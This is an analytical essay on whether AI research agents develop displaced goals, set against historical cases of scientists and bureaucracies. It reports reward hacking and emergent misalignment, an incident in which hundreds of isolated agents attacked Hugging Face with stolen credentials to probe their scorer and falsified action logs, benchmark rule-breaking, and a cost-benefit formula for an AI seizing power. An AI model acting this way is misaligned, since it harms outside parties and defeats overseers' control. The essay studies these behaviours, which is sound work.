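Earlier experiments had shown that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. If learning to game a test had the same effect, it would support the third prediction and go beyond it.

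*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports in an appendix that OpenAI researchers trained o3-mini on coding tasks with a weak grader, and it learned to cheat. With a strong grader, the same model did not cheat. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating and compared both cheating models with versions that had not learned to cheat.

Neither cheating model gave any misaligned answers on the researchers' main measure. The researchers then looked for subtler effects with three tests of deception, and concluded that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behaviour. In the GPT-4o version, an internal pattern that they associate with a toxic persona also became more active.

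The contrast between the two graders shows how a badly set task can teach a model to cheat. Any later deception on other tasks is better evidence of displacement, because nobody rewarded it there. But a model that deceives in a test of honesty has not necessarily come to value high scores, and the zero on the main measure is evidence against a complete change in the model's character. The experiment therefore only partially supports the third prediction.

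### Two agents that stopped early

None of these experiments tests for a research drive in the strict sense, which would show in how an agent uses freedom, time and money. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents a good deal of all three. Each agent received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credits for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results.

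The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and started with ideas much like the authors' own, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent that studied personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, most of them on weak evidence. It never changed course in the 110 hours left before its original deadline, and it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

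Each agent spent well under half of its $3,000, although the instructions encouraged them to use the money and they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. A scientist who could not leave a problem alone would hardly have behaved like this. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents don't grasp how much they can do in an hour, which is enough time for them to reread and edit a paper many times. If so, the agents may have a weak drive to do research that their poor judgement of time hides, but a strong drive should have kept them working while they had money left.

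The researchers also examined the code and the raw record of what the models wrote, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. In a survey beforehand, seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to select favourable results. Instead, the agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subordinate agents did make up or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case.

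The agents showed one small sign of preferring flattering scores. They could consult several AI reviewers, and both agents cited the approval of the most lenient one in their final reports. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. The agents usually responded to its criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without rethinking the experiments. They also exceeded the page limit and ignored rules they had acknowledged at the start about how long to explore.

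Most of this is incompetence at research, but the task was also flawed because it required the agents to produce a paper and did not let them report failure. This may have pushed one agent towards its sweeping negative conclusion.

Two papers are a small sample, and the lead researchers were known to doubt that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they acknowledge that this view could have influenced the study and say they would like to have people who disagree with them on the core team next time.

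They also repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left to test the best one properly or write the paper. The program around the model restarted it whenever it stopped with money and time left, so although this looks more like an agent absorbed in its problem, the spending doesn't show whether the model would have continued on its own.

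## What AI agents do when a rule stands in the way of a result

The history of the atomic and hydrogen bombs suggests how a driven research agent would break a rule. It would first recognize the rule, as Oppenheimer did when he signed the annex opposing the hydrogen bomb. It would then find a reason to go on, as Rotblat did when he reasoned that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Seeing colleagues do the same would reassure it. It would keep working after the original purpose was gone, as nearly everyone at Los Alamos did once it was clear that Germany had no bomb.

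An agent that only wanted to finish its task or get a high score could also recognize a rule, excuse itself for breaking it, and copy its peers. A research drive differs in that it keeps the agent working when neither the task nor the score calls for it.

### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. About 1,200 agents, many with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

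METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of why they did it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and examined over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model". Most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

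The agents had already worked out how to produce the benchmark's answers themselves, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by a forbidden route. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted their flags within hours and received full marks. Instead, many spent days looking for a way to make a forbidden answer look legitimate, hoping that Hugging Face held clues about how the scorer worked. Journalists at first thought that the agents wanted the answers, and Platformer later corrected its coverage on this point.

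METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and these were among the most common:

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
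| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The main motive for around 60% of them was to learn about the scorer, and for roughly 30% it was to get solutions or other agents' records. In his summary of the investigation, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason.

The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. This bias could make the agents' motives look better than they were. It is less likely to explain why nearly all of the agents mentioned the scorer, because that motive is unflattering.

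### Whether the agents knew the rule

The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often knew they were doing something unintended. It found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR (2025) had reported the same pattern a year earlier in simpler cases, where models cheated even though they knew users did not want them to.

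A controlled experiment provides similar evidence. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated organizations, each with staff, internal documents and office software. In each of the 97 scenarios, the agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule, such as by making a payment that still lacked a second signature. Everyone who could approve an exception was away, so an agent that followed the rule had to stop slightly short of the goal and report back.

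Some of the agents had an extra instruction to keep going until the task was done. In 98.3% of the cases where these agents broke a rule in an internal document, the rule had appeared in front of them before they began using the office software. In a sample of 98 that another model examined, 87 had written the rule down in their reasoning before acting. Very few of the violations therefore happened because the agents did not know the rule.

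Oppenheimer had stated an ethical objection of his own, which goes further than recognizing a rule. Some of the July agents also raised ethical doubts. One asked itself whether the attack was ethical, and another decided that it was malicious and stayed out of it. A third chose not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. METR found that such doubts rarely limited what agents did.

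### The reasons they gave for going on

One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As in the human cases, the agent acknowledged the rule, gave an excuse for breaking it and pointed to colleagues who were doing the same.

The agent's excuse is almost the reverse of Oppenheimer's. He dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb once it looked feasible, whereas the agent gave the impossibility of its task as a reason to continue. Proof that a flaw can't be exploited answers the question of whether it can, so it is a problem only for someone who still has to produce a flag.

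In the *Unfinished-Bench* sample, agents with the extra instruction appealed to the user's goal in 83% of their violations. Among agents that had stopped on the same tasks without that instruction, 88% cited the rule or the missing approval. In 52 of 178 sampled violations, agents found the normal procedure blocked and used an option meant for other circumstances. One of them first wrote that the option was for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, which was not its situation.

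The justifications that agents write resemble the rationales that scientists gave, and in both cases the writer may be justifying something they would have done anyway. With an agent, an experimenter can at least remove the justification and run the same agent again to see whether it acts differently, which nobody could do with Rotblat.

METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it but did not look for one. Greenblatt adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they tried to hide something, it was mostly from the scorer they imagined.

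### What the other agents changed

Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent showed that it could reach private files. Social pressure may explain this, but an agent pursuing its own goal would also have reason to copy an approach that had just worked.

Several agents went further and volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could help the others learn about the scorer. One reasoned that it would never see the result and that helping would be altruistic. Another hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget until others persuaded it.

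An agent that cared only about its own score would not volunteer if it still had a chance of passing. Many volunteers thought they had no chance, because they had already seen their flag by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to disqualify them. The hesitant agent reasoned that its utility might already be near zero. Engaged followership, or identification with a shared project, describes this behaviour better than curiosity does. The cause may also be simpler, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases. METR did not investigate this possibility.

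Other agents could also hold an agent back. One agent proposed to the group that it email the owner of a private data set to ask for access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped the plan. The agent that vetoed it had found the stolen credentials and helped start the attack.

There was no comparison group of isolated agents facing the same impossible tasks, so nobody can say how much the presence of other agents mattered in July. Other agents aren't necessary for rule-breaking in general, because the *Unfinished-Bench* agents broke rules while working alone.

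### Whether they continued after the purpose had gone

The July agents had usable answers within hours and kept working for days. They did not know that the answers would pass, so from their point of view they still had a reason to work. They resemble Rotblat's colleagues in early 1944, when a German bomb still seemed possible, more than those who stayed after that fear had gone.

Activity related to Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12. METR says this was because many agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced no useful information about the scorer. The agents whose runs ended probably didn't choose to stop, since a large number stopped at the same moment, apparently shut down by an outside process. One agent that had coordinated hundreds of others seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to the test, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so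 it may have just run out of budget.

One agent invented a way to learn about the scorer during grading and prepared an experiment that used it, but removed the experiment minutes before submitting its work. It thought it already had enough evidence that its answer would pass, and it did not want to risk its task for a small gain in knowledge. An agent with a strong research drive would have been tempted to run the experiment.

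Some agents seemed interested in more than the task. One built a tool for "the intellectual value", in METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, and because it might help a peer. Another, which played a leading part in the attack, hoped that old records might contain novel exploration even if they didn't solve its problem. In METR's sample, 44 of the 100 agents showed opportunistic exploration. But agents also explore when they have no better idea how to reach their goal, and nobody in July told these agents that the work was over.

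### Whether they only did what someone asked

Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, treats recent cybersecurity incidents as a preview of losing control of AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, holds instead that the agents were told to hack and did so. The same objection applies to the tests that Trajectory Labs ran in autumn 2026, in which agents were told never to give up. An agent that then refuses to stop is, to some extent, following its instructions.

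Developers also have good reason to want persistent agents, because persistence has helped to produce results in mathematics. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident has a section headed "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment".

The earlier paper *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) describes 40 scenarios in which an agent is under pressure to improve a performance figure and can do so by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has two versions, to help separate obedience from initiative. In the mandated version, the agent is ordered to achieve the outcome. In the incentivized version, it is only judged by the figure, so any decision to break the constraint is more clearly its own. For instance, a delivery company could order an agent to report 98% of parcels as on time, or only judge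 it by that percentage.

The violation rates of the 12 models ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most were at least 25%. These figures alone do not show how much of the misconduct followed an order. The 0.0% rate shows that pressure to perform need not make a model break constraints.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of an instruction to persist by running every task with and without it. In the runs with it, the user asked the agent not to stop until the work was fully done, and a program sent the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The researchers also varied whether the user stated the rule along with the task or the rule appeared only in an internal document.

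| | Rule from the user | Rule in a document |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of 12 models, no instruction to persist | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Average of 12 models, with persistence | 8.5% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no instruction to persist | 12.9% | 64.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with persistence | 15.5% | 89.7% |

When the rules were in documents, telling agents to keep going added 11.4 percentage points to the violation rate, about a quarter of the 43.6% total. Agents would presumably have committed most of the other violations anyway. The reminders caused only part of the increase, since half of the added violations happened before the first reminder.

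However, the difference between the columns supports Mitchell. The rule and the workplace were the same in both, but agents broke the rule far less often when it came from the person who gave them the task. They seem to have put the user's request above the organization's rules. This is a kind of excessive obedience rather than the pursuit of a private goal, as when an employee pays an unapproved invoice because a colleague asked him to.

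Her objection that the agents did what they were asked fits the July incident less well, because those agents used means that their instructions ruled out to pursue the result their task called for. It is still a useful correction, because it removes the need to suppose that the agents had acquired a new goal of their own.

The models also differed widely. Without persistence, six of the 12 broke document rules in 50 to 66% of tasks, and the other six in 0.5 to 6.2%. Even with persistence, GLM 5.3 broke them in only 1.0%. Some rates were low because the model was less capable. For example, gpt-oss-20b often failed to use the office software at all. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they tested only open models, so the results may not hold for the most advanced commercial systems.

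Boudry, a Belgian philosopher, made a broader deflationary argument in a comment thread, calling the goals of such systems "myopic, pre-programmed objectives" with no stake in the system's own continuation. The July volunteers partly support this, since they agreed to end their own runs. But they are harder to describe as myopic, because they did so for information that only others could use.

### Task, score or research

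The July incident fits score-seeking best of the three dispositions that people call a research drive. The agents had the flag and wanted credit for it, so they were willing to fake evidence that they had earned it. They did a good deal of research, with experiments, hypotheses and a division of labour, but they were studying the scorer. The agents that gave up their own chances for the group don't fit neatly, though they still hoped to gain a passing score for others.

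The behavior of the *Unfinished-Bench* agents is closer to task persistence. Their users asked for office work and offered no points for it, and the agents usually cited the user's goal to justify breaking the rule. Violations in Li's incentivized scenarios look more like score-seeking, because the pressure there comes from a performance figure.

A research drive in the strict sense isn't needed to explain these results, but the studies don't rule one out, because none of them separates wanting to do research from wanting to finish the task. In July, learning about the scorer was both an interesting problem and the apparent way to pass. The *Unfinished-Bench* tasks were office work, with nothing to discover.

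### A test that would separate them

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to investigate which motives lay behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. METR's own investigators could not do this for the July incident because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. An experiment designed in advance could answer these questions better.

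The researchers would give an agent an open scientific question and a specific product to deliver, such as a short report on why a training method fails in small models. After a few days, when the agent had a promising lead, they would tell it that its score was final. They would then vary whether the task was finished and whether the question was still open.

| Situation after the message | Task persistence | Score-seeking | Research drive |
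|---|---|---|---|
| Report accepted, question still open | Stops | Stops | Looks for a way to continue |
| Report unfinished, question already answered elsewhere | Finishes the report | Stops | Turns to a new question |
| Task cancelled, question still open | Tries to finish the report | Stops | Tries to continue, even beyond the report |

The case where the agent's report has already been accepted is the most informative, because neither the task nor the score gives the agent a reason to continue. The researchers would tell it plainly to stop and leave the remaining processors for another team. If it used them anyway, it would be breaking a rule to pursue the research question. The test would have to run in a closed simulation, where the agent could do no harm.

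Some agents would probably carry on out of habit, as the models in the simulated investment fund did when they copied their own earlier behaviour. To allow for this, the researchers would accept other agents' reports after telling them that someone had fully answered the question. The part of the behaviour that depends on the research itself is then

research effect = share continuing when the question is open − share continuing when it is answered

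If 30 of 200 agents continued with an open question and 26 of 200 with an answered one, the difference would be 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. If 60 continued with the open question instead of 30, the difference would be 17 points and probably not due to chance. Repeating the comparison with dull clerical work would show whether agents persist with research in particular or with any unfinished task.

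The researchers would also have to vary the agent's record, giving some agents the message with their full working history and others the message with only a one-page summary. If the effect vanished in the agents given only the summary, it would depend on the record and not on a lasting goal in the model. The researchers would also have to vary how closely the agent believed people were watching.

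How an agent tried to continue its research would matter as much as whether it tried. An agent that asked for another hour on the processors and accepted a refusal would show an interest in research that its developers might welcome. The forecasts of catastrophe concern an agent that takes the processors after being refused.

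## Where the analogies break down

The two human analogies lead to opposite predictions for that test. An agent that resembled Merton's official would release the processors because its instructions required it, while one that resembled a driven scientist would treat the same message as an obstacle. Someone who chose the analogy after seeing the result could explain either outcome.

### The timid official and the bold scientist

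This freedom of choice makes the two analogies useless as evidence when people use them together. Suppose that an agent like the official has an 80% chance of stopping and an agent like the scientist has a 20% chance. A forecaster who thinks that each comparison is equally likely to apply expects the agent to stop with probability

0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5

Neither result could be evidence for or against this forecast, because someone who had never heard of either precedent could have made the same forecast by guessing at random.

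The forecaster can avoid this by saying beforehand which comparison applies. Merton's scheme offers a way to choose. He expected ritualism from people who had absorbed the rules to an extreme degree, and rule-breaking from people who had absorbed the goal more than the rules. The nearest equivalent to what a person absorbed is what a model's grader rewarded. The scheme would then predict that an agent that earned points only for findings will break procedure when a finding is within reach, and that an agent that lost points for every departure from a template will keep to the template even when it no longer makes sense. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with each grader.

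The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that one agent can behave like both the official and the scientist. The agents ignored the limit on which systems they could attack, thinking this would not lose them points, yet they spent days trying to satisfy a check that they wrongly expected from the grader. Which of the two an agent resembles may therefore depend on which rules it expects the grader to enforce.

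### Whom the agent betrays

The physicists who objected to the hydrogen bomb and then worked on it violated their stated ethics, but they did what their government wanted. The forecast about AI concerns an agent that turns on the people who direct it. Taken literally, the driven-scientist analogy suggests a different danger, an AI that helps its developers with work its written principles forbid. If a manager asked such an AI to work on a weapon that posed an interesting design problem, it might object at first and then design the weapon, while remaining under the manager's control.

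| Agent | Whom or what it served | Whom or what it went against |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer after 1951 | The government | His own stated objection |
| He Jiankui | Mainly himself, according to the court | Regulators, and principles he had published |
| The July agents | Their assigned task, or their score | The limits in their instructions, and Hugging Face |
| Agent-4 in *AI 2027* | Its own goals | The company that built it |

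He Jiankui is the closest human match because he deceived the people who were supposed to supervise him. But he apparently wanted fame and profit, which makes him a better precedent for score-seeking than for a research drive.

Violating one's own principles and disobeying one's superiors are more closely linked for a model than for a person. Oppenheimer's conscience and his government's wishes came from different sources, so he could go against one and follow the other. A model's principles come largely from a specification that its developers wrote, so a model that overrides them also disobeys its developers' stated wishes, though a company might tolerate this when the work is useful. If training then rewarded the model for overriding one principle, the effect could spread to others, much as training on insecure code has led models to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

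### From a displaced goal to a takeover

Organizations that lost sight of their purpose mostly became worse at their jobs. Blau's hurried interviewers placed few applicants, and Michels's party grew too cautious to pursue the changes it existed to bring about. Neither organization came to dominate society. An AI that followed the same pattern would probably waste computing power and produce useless findings. This weakens the forecast of catastrophe more than the forecast of displacement.

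Some organizations do seek power. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superhuman AI, points to corporations that acquire political influence to weaken regulation, become secretive, and undermine research showing that their conduct is harmful. It predicts that powerful AI systems will do the same much faster. But shareholders want corporations to make a profit, so these examples show what a determined agent may do to achieve the goal it was given. They don't show that a displaced goal leads to power-seeking.

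Corporations also face legal limits. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, Kuipers (2012) describes corporations as artificial agents that people already live with, which can own property, sign contracts and be punished for crimes. He considers the risk of a robot takeover very small and worries more about making corporations behave responsibly. But a fine deters a corporation because the corporation has money to lose, and it would not deter a model in the same way. The record of corporations under law may therefore understate how badly an AI would behave without an equivalent restraint.

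An agent with a displaced goal would need several other properties before it tried to seize power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets them out in an essay on when AIs would seek power against their developers' intentions:

1. The agent can make plans and choose between them by some standard.
2. These plans drive what it does.
3. It carries a plan through and does not abandon it for something else.
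4. The plans that it considers include some for seizing power.
5. It cares at least a little about what its actions bring about in the world.
6. It cares far enough ahead for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little use for processors that it would take a day to steal.
7. Seizing power is better, by its own standards, than the best alternative.

A takeover also requires the attempt to succeed. Merton's official would not meet the fifth condition, because he cares about following the procedure and no longer cares about its results. An agent with a research drive would meet that condition and probably the sixth, since research projects are long.

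Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that meet the first six conditions, or something close to them, because companies want AIs that can run experiments or manage a business. He is less sure about the seventh. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has an even chance of success, and if she succeeds she must live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. A simple version of the comparison is

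p · (A − I) − (1 − p) · F > S

where p is the chance of success, A is the value of the power gained, I is the agent's aversion to what it must do on the way, F is the cost of failure, and S is the value of the best alternative. The table gives invented values for S and I, with A at 100 and F at 50.

| Value of the best alternative (S) | Aversion to the means (I) | Chance of success needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
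| 60 | 30 | 92% |
| 60 | 10 | 79% |
| 20 | 30 | 58% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |

An agent with a research drive might be easier to satisfy than most, because its developers want research too. Cancelling a project lowers S, but offering the agent another one raises it again. Such offers work only while the agent is unsure that its attempt would succeed. If p is close to 1, as Carlsmith notes it is in the classic scenarios about superintelligence, the consequences of failure hardly affect the agent's choice, and it does better by making the attempt in all four rows.

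Many writers treat the seventh condition as nearly automatic. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all seek it. Boudry calls this argument "weak and speculative" in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges two mathematical results cited in support of the argument, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and one by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Carlsmith accepts that power is widely useful but points out that an agent can have some reason to seek it without having sufficient reason.

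People debating AI risk often add that most possible goals have no place for humans, a step that *Why They Disagree* (2025) found when it reconstructed their arguments. Goal displacement does little to support this claim. An agent that came to value research would do so because its developers had rewarded research, so its goal would not be a random draw from all possible goals. However, research progress pursued for its own sake still leaves people out, even though it resembles what the developers wanted.

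Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, thinks a catastrophe from accidentally misaligned superintelligence is unlikely because it depends on a chain of untested assumptions. If each of Carlsmith's seven conditions and the success of the attempt had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all eight holding would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. At 95% each, it would be 66%. The result depends almost entirely on the probabilities chosen, and the conditions are not independent, because building a capable long-term planner satisfies several of them at once. The calculation still shows that someone who has established goal displacement has yet to make most of the argument for a takeover.

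### What employees supply and a reward function leaves out

People bring careers, families and a conscience to a job, and employers rely on this more than their contracts suggest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that nobody can write a complete contract, which would specify the employee's reward for every action in every circumstance. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. They argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that these gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

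Their main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. The room was empty during training, but later a vase stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person whose contract pays only for moving boxes would walk around the vase. If she broke it, she would expect to pay for the damage or lose her job or her reputation, and she would feel ashamed. Her contract therefore has implied terms that she can work out from the society around her. She can also tell when they don't apply, for example if the boxes hold medical equipment that a patient urgently needs.

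A flawed measure may therefore distort a model's behavior more than the record of human organizations suggests. Most Chicago teachers did not falsify their pupils' answers, and Blau's cooperative interviewers shared job openings even though the statistics rewarded hoarding them. If shame or professional pride held them back, an agent without any equivalent should exploit the same measure more thoroughly. This strengthens the prediction that agents will seek high scores, but not the prediction that they will develop a drive to do research.

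The example is partly out of date, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people condemn. A current model controlling the robot could probably predict that people would object if it hit the vase. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want an AI both to predict what a community would judge wrong and to give that judgement weight in its decisions. The *Unfinished-Bench* agents could often do only the first, since most of those in the sample wrote the rule down before they broke it. In July, too, ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

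One remedy employers use does not carry over easily to AI agents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that an employer may do better to weaken the incentive for measurable work so that staff don't neglect the rest. For instance, a school might pay a teacher a fixed salary regardless of test scores. This works if the teacher has other reasons to teach well. In reinforcement learning, if every attempt at a task earns the same reward, the reward R equals the baseline b in the update rule, so the weights don't change and the model learns nothing from the task. Any tendency to do the unmeasured part of the work well would have to come from earlier training or from another grader.

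### Boudry's case that an AI wants nothing

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry draws a more reassuring conclusion from the origin of a model's motives. He thinks the word "goal" covers two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and belong to a self that tries to preserve itself, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. A moth with deceptive markings benefits when the deception works because its genes spread. A deployed language model has no such stake, so in Boudry's view it only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love.

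If he is right, the weakest human parallels are those that depend on self-interest, such as the party leaders who protected their salaries or the officials who waited for their pensions. Boudry also cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that many AI products combine dozens of specialized models for short tasks, with no lasting entity that could hold a goal.

Boudry's account of how AIs develop supports the same view. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to animal domestication, because people decide which systems to keep and can select for docility. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that distinguishes between breeders controlling which AIs reproduce and AIs reproducing in an open environment without human control. Boudry agrees that AIs could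 become dangerous in an open environment and supports a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves.

But domestication can produce drives as well as docility. Breeders selected border collies to herd sheep, and pet collies sometimes try to herd children. A pet collie isn't seeking power, and its herding no longer serves the purpose it was bred for. This behavior is closer to a research drive than anything in the record of bureaucracies. The example also supports Boudry in one respect, since a well-trained collie stops when its owner calls.

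Boudry's distinction also leaves open what a model will do. An agent that used the processors after being ordered to stop would cause the same trouble whether or not it had a self or anything to gain. One reader replied to Boudry that agents now pursue goals over increasingly long periods, and cited the attack on Hugging Face as the work of a longer-running AI.

### Many people, and many copies of one model

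An organization contains people with different aims. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) defines a goal as a summary of what an entity is trying to achieve, and warns that such summaries can leave out competing goals. As an example of how organizations drift, Kokotajlo imagines a company with a humanitarian mission that grows tenfold, mostly by hiring people for products, communications and legal work. Nobody abandons the mission, but the company gains momentum towards ordinary business. Copies of a single model could not displace a goal through this kind of hiring.

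On the other hand, an organization whose members disagree has some protection that a group of copies may lack. Suppose that 50 employees know about a fraud and that each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If 50 copies of a model all decide the same way, the chance remains 5%. The July incident fits this concern, because none of the hundreds of agents that took part tried to alert a human. This difference makes a displaced goal more dangerous once a model has one, but it doesn't make displacement more likely.

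Copies do not always act alike, since each has its own task and its own record of earlier steps. In July, one agent refused to join the attack and another vetoed a plan to trick a person. METR found that the agents needed conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid getting in each other's way, and that cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. The agents also developed a hierarchy. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents in a random sample had received work that originated with it. Agents that acted as recruiters pressured others to risk their own tasks. A reader of these records would recognize the group as an organization, even though nearly all of its members had the same weights.

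A change could also spread through the copies after training. *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* suggests that a copy might reach a new conclusion about its values after thinking for longer than it ever had in testing, and then share it with the others. Or a major news event could prompt many copies to reconsider at once. The essay cites no case of either.

### Testing, inspection and retraining

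Researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one condition at a time, whereas Oppenheimer faced his decision only once. They can also read the model's written reasoning, examine its internal workings, and retrain it. If developers look for a research drive, these methods weaken the prediction that it would go unnoticed until it caused a disaster.

Repeated testing has a statistical limit. If an agent behaves well in n independent tests, an experimenter can be about 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below

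3 / n

With 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1%, so a million similar runs could still include 1,000 incidents. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* argues that they may not, because deployed AIs are likely to think for longer and to meet situations that no tester imagined. It compares them to a busy professional who never questions his life until he has a few weeks off, then leaves his job and his marriage, which a test during a normal working week would not have predicted.

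In the July records, METR could read the agents' reasoning, which no historian can do for the scientists at Los Alamos. But in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made false entries in the record of their actions. The false entries METR saw were all small tests, though it could not rule out subtler changes. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of model time, and the models that did most of the reading missed some of the tampering.

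Boudry concedes to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that developers may have to judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour, but he replies that breeders did this for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a wrong goal can survive this kind of selection. A developer who watched the mouse reach the cheese in the corner of every training maze could not tell from its behaviour that it was heading for the corner rather than the cheese.

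Retraining may become harder as a model develops. Kokotajlo expects a model's goals to change less in later training, partly because most change happens early and partly because a model that understands its training might behave well to keep its goals, though he is unsure this would happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the same problem in economic terms. An agent that foresees a change to its reward function may withhold information to prevent it. Until a model can resist retraining in these ways, developers can reverse a bad change by going back to an earlier copy, which managers cannot do with employees.

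### Patterns learned from human writing

The analogies are stronger because language models learn from text written by people. Rats and humans break down a poison in similar ways because they share an ancestor, and the training text gives models a comparable link to people. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that much of what people call misalignment is a structural feature of human exchange, which language models necessarily learn and reproduce. On this view, a model that has learned how driven scientists talk and behave can act like one without having human curiosity.

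This would give the comparison with scientists the shared mechanism it otherwise lacks, but the model would learn from the written record, including its distortions. In the earlier illustration, only 5% of the scientists who objected to a fascinating project joined it, but they made up 80% of the objectors in the history books. A historian would try to correct that error, but a model trained on the same books might learn that most scientists who object to such a project join it anyway. Its training data would also include examples of restraint, such as Rotblat and the 1974 moratorium, though probably fewer of them.

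One objection to this argument is that a model that has read about every kind of person has no particular reason to become one of them. Pretraining lets it play many roles, or personas, and later training settles it into one, usually a helpful assistant. A driven scientist would then be just another role the model can play on request. This is a good objection to the claim that reading alone creates a research drive. It is weaker for research agents, because developers then reward them for results over long tasks, and in human writing the people who get exceptional results are often obsessive. Training could therefore favour that persona without anybody choosing it. OpenAI found that a pattern associated with a toxic persona became more active in a model trained on examples of cheating, which suggests that such a shift is possible, but no experiment described here has produced an obsessive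 researcher in this way.

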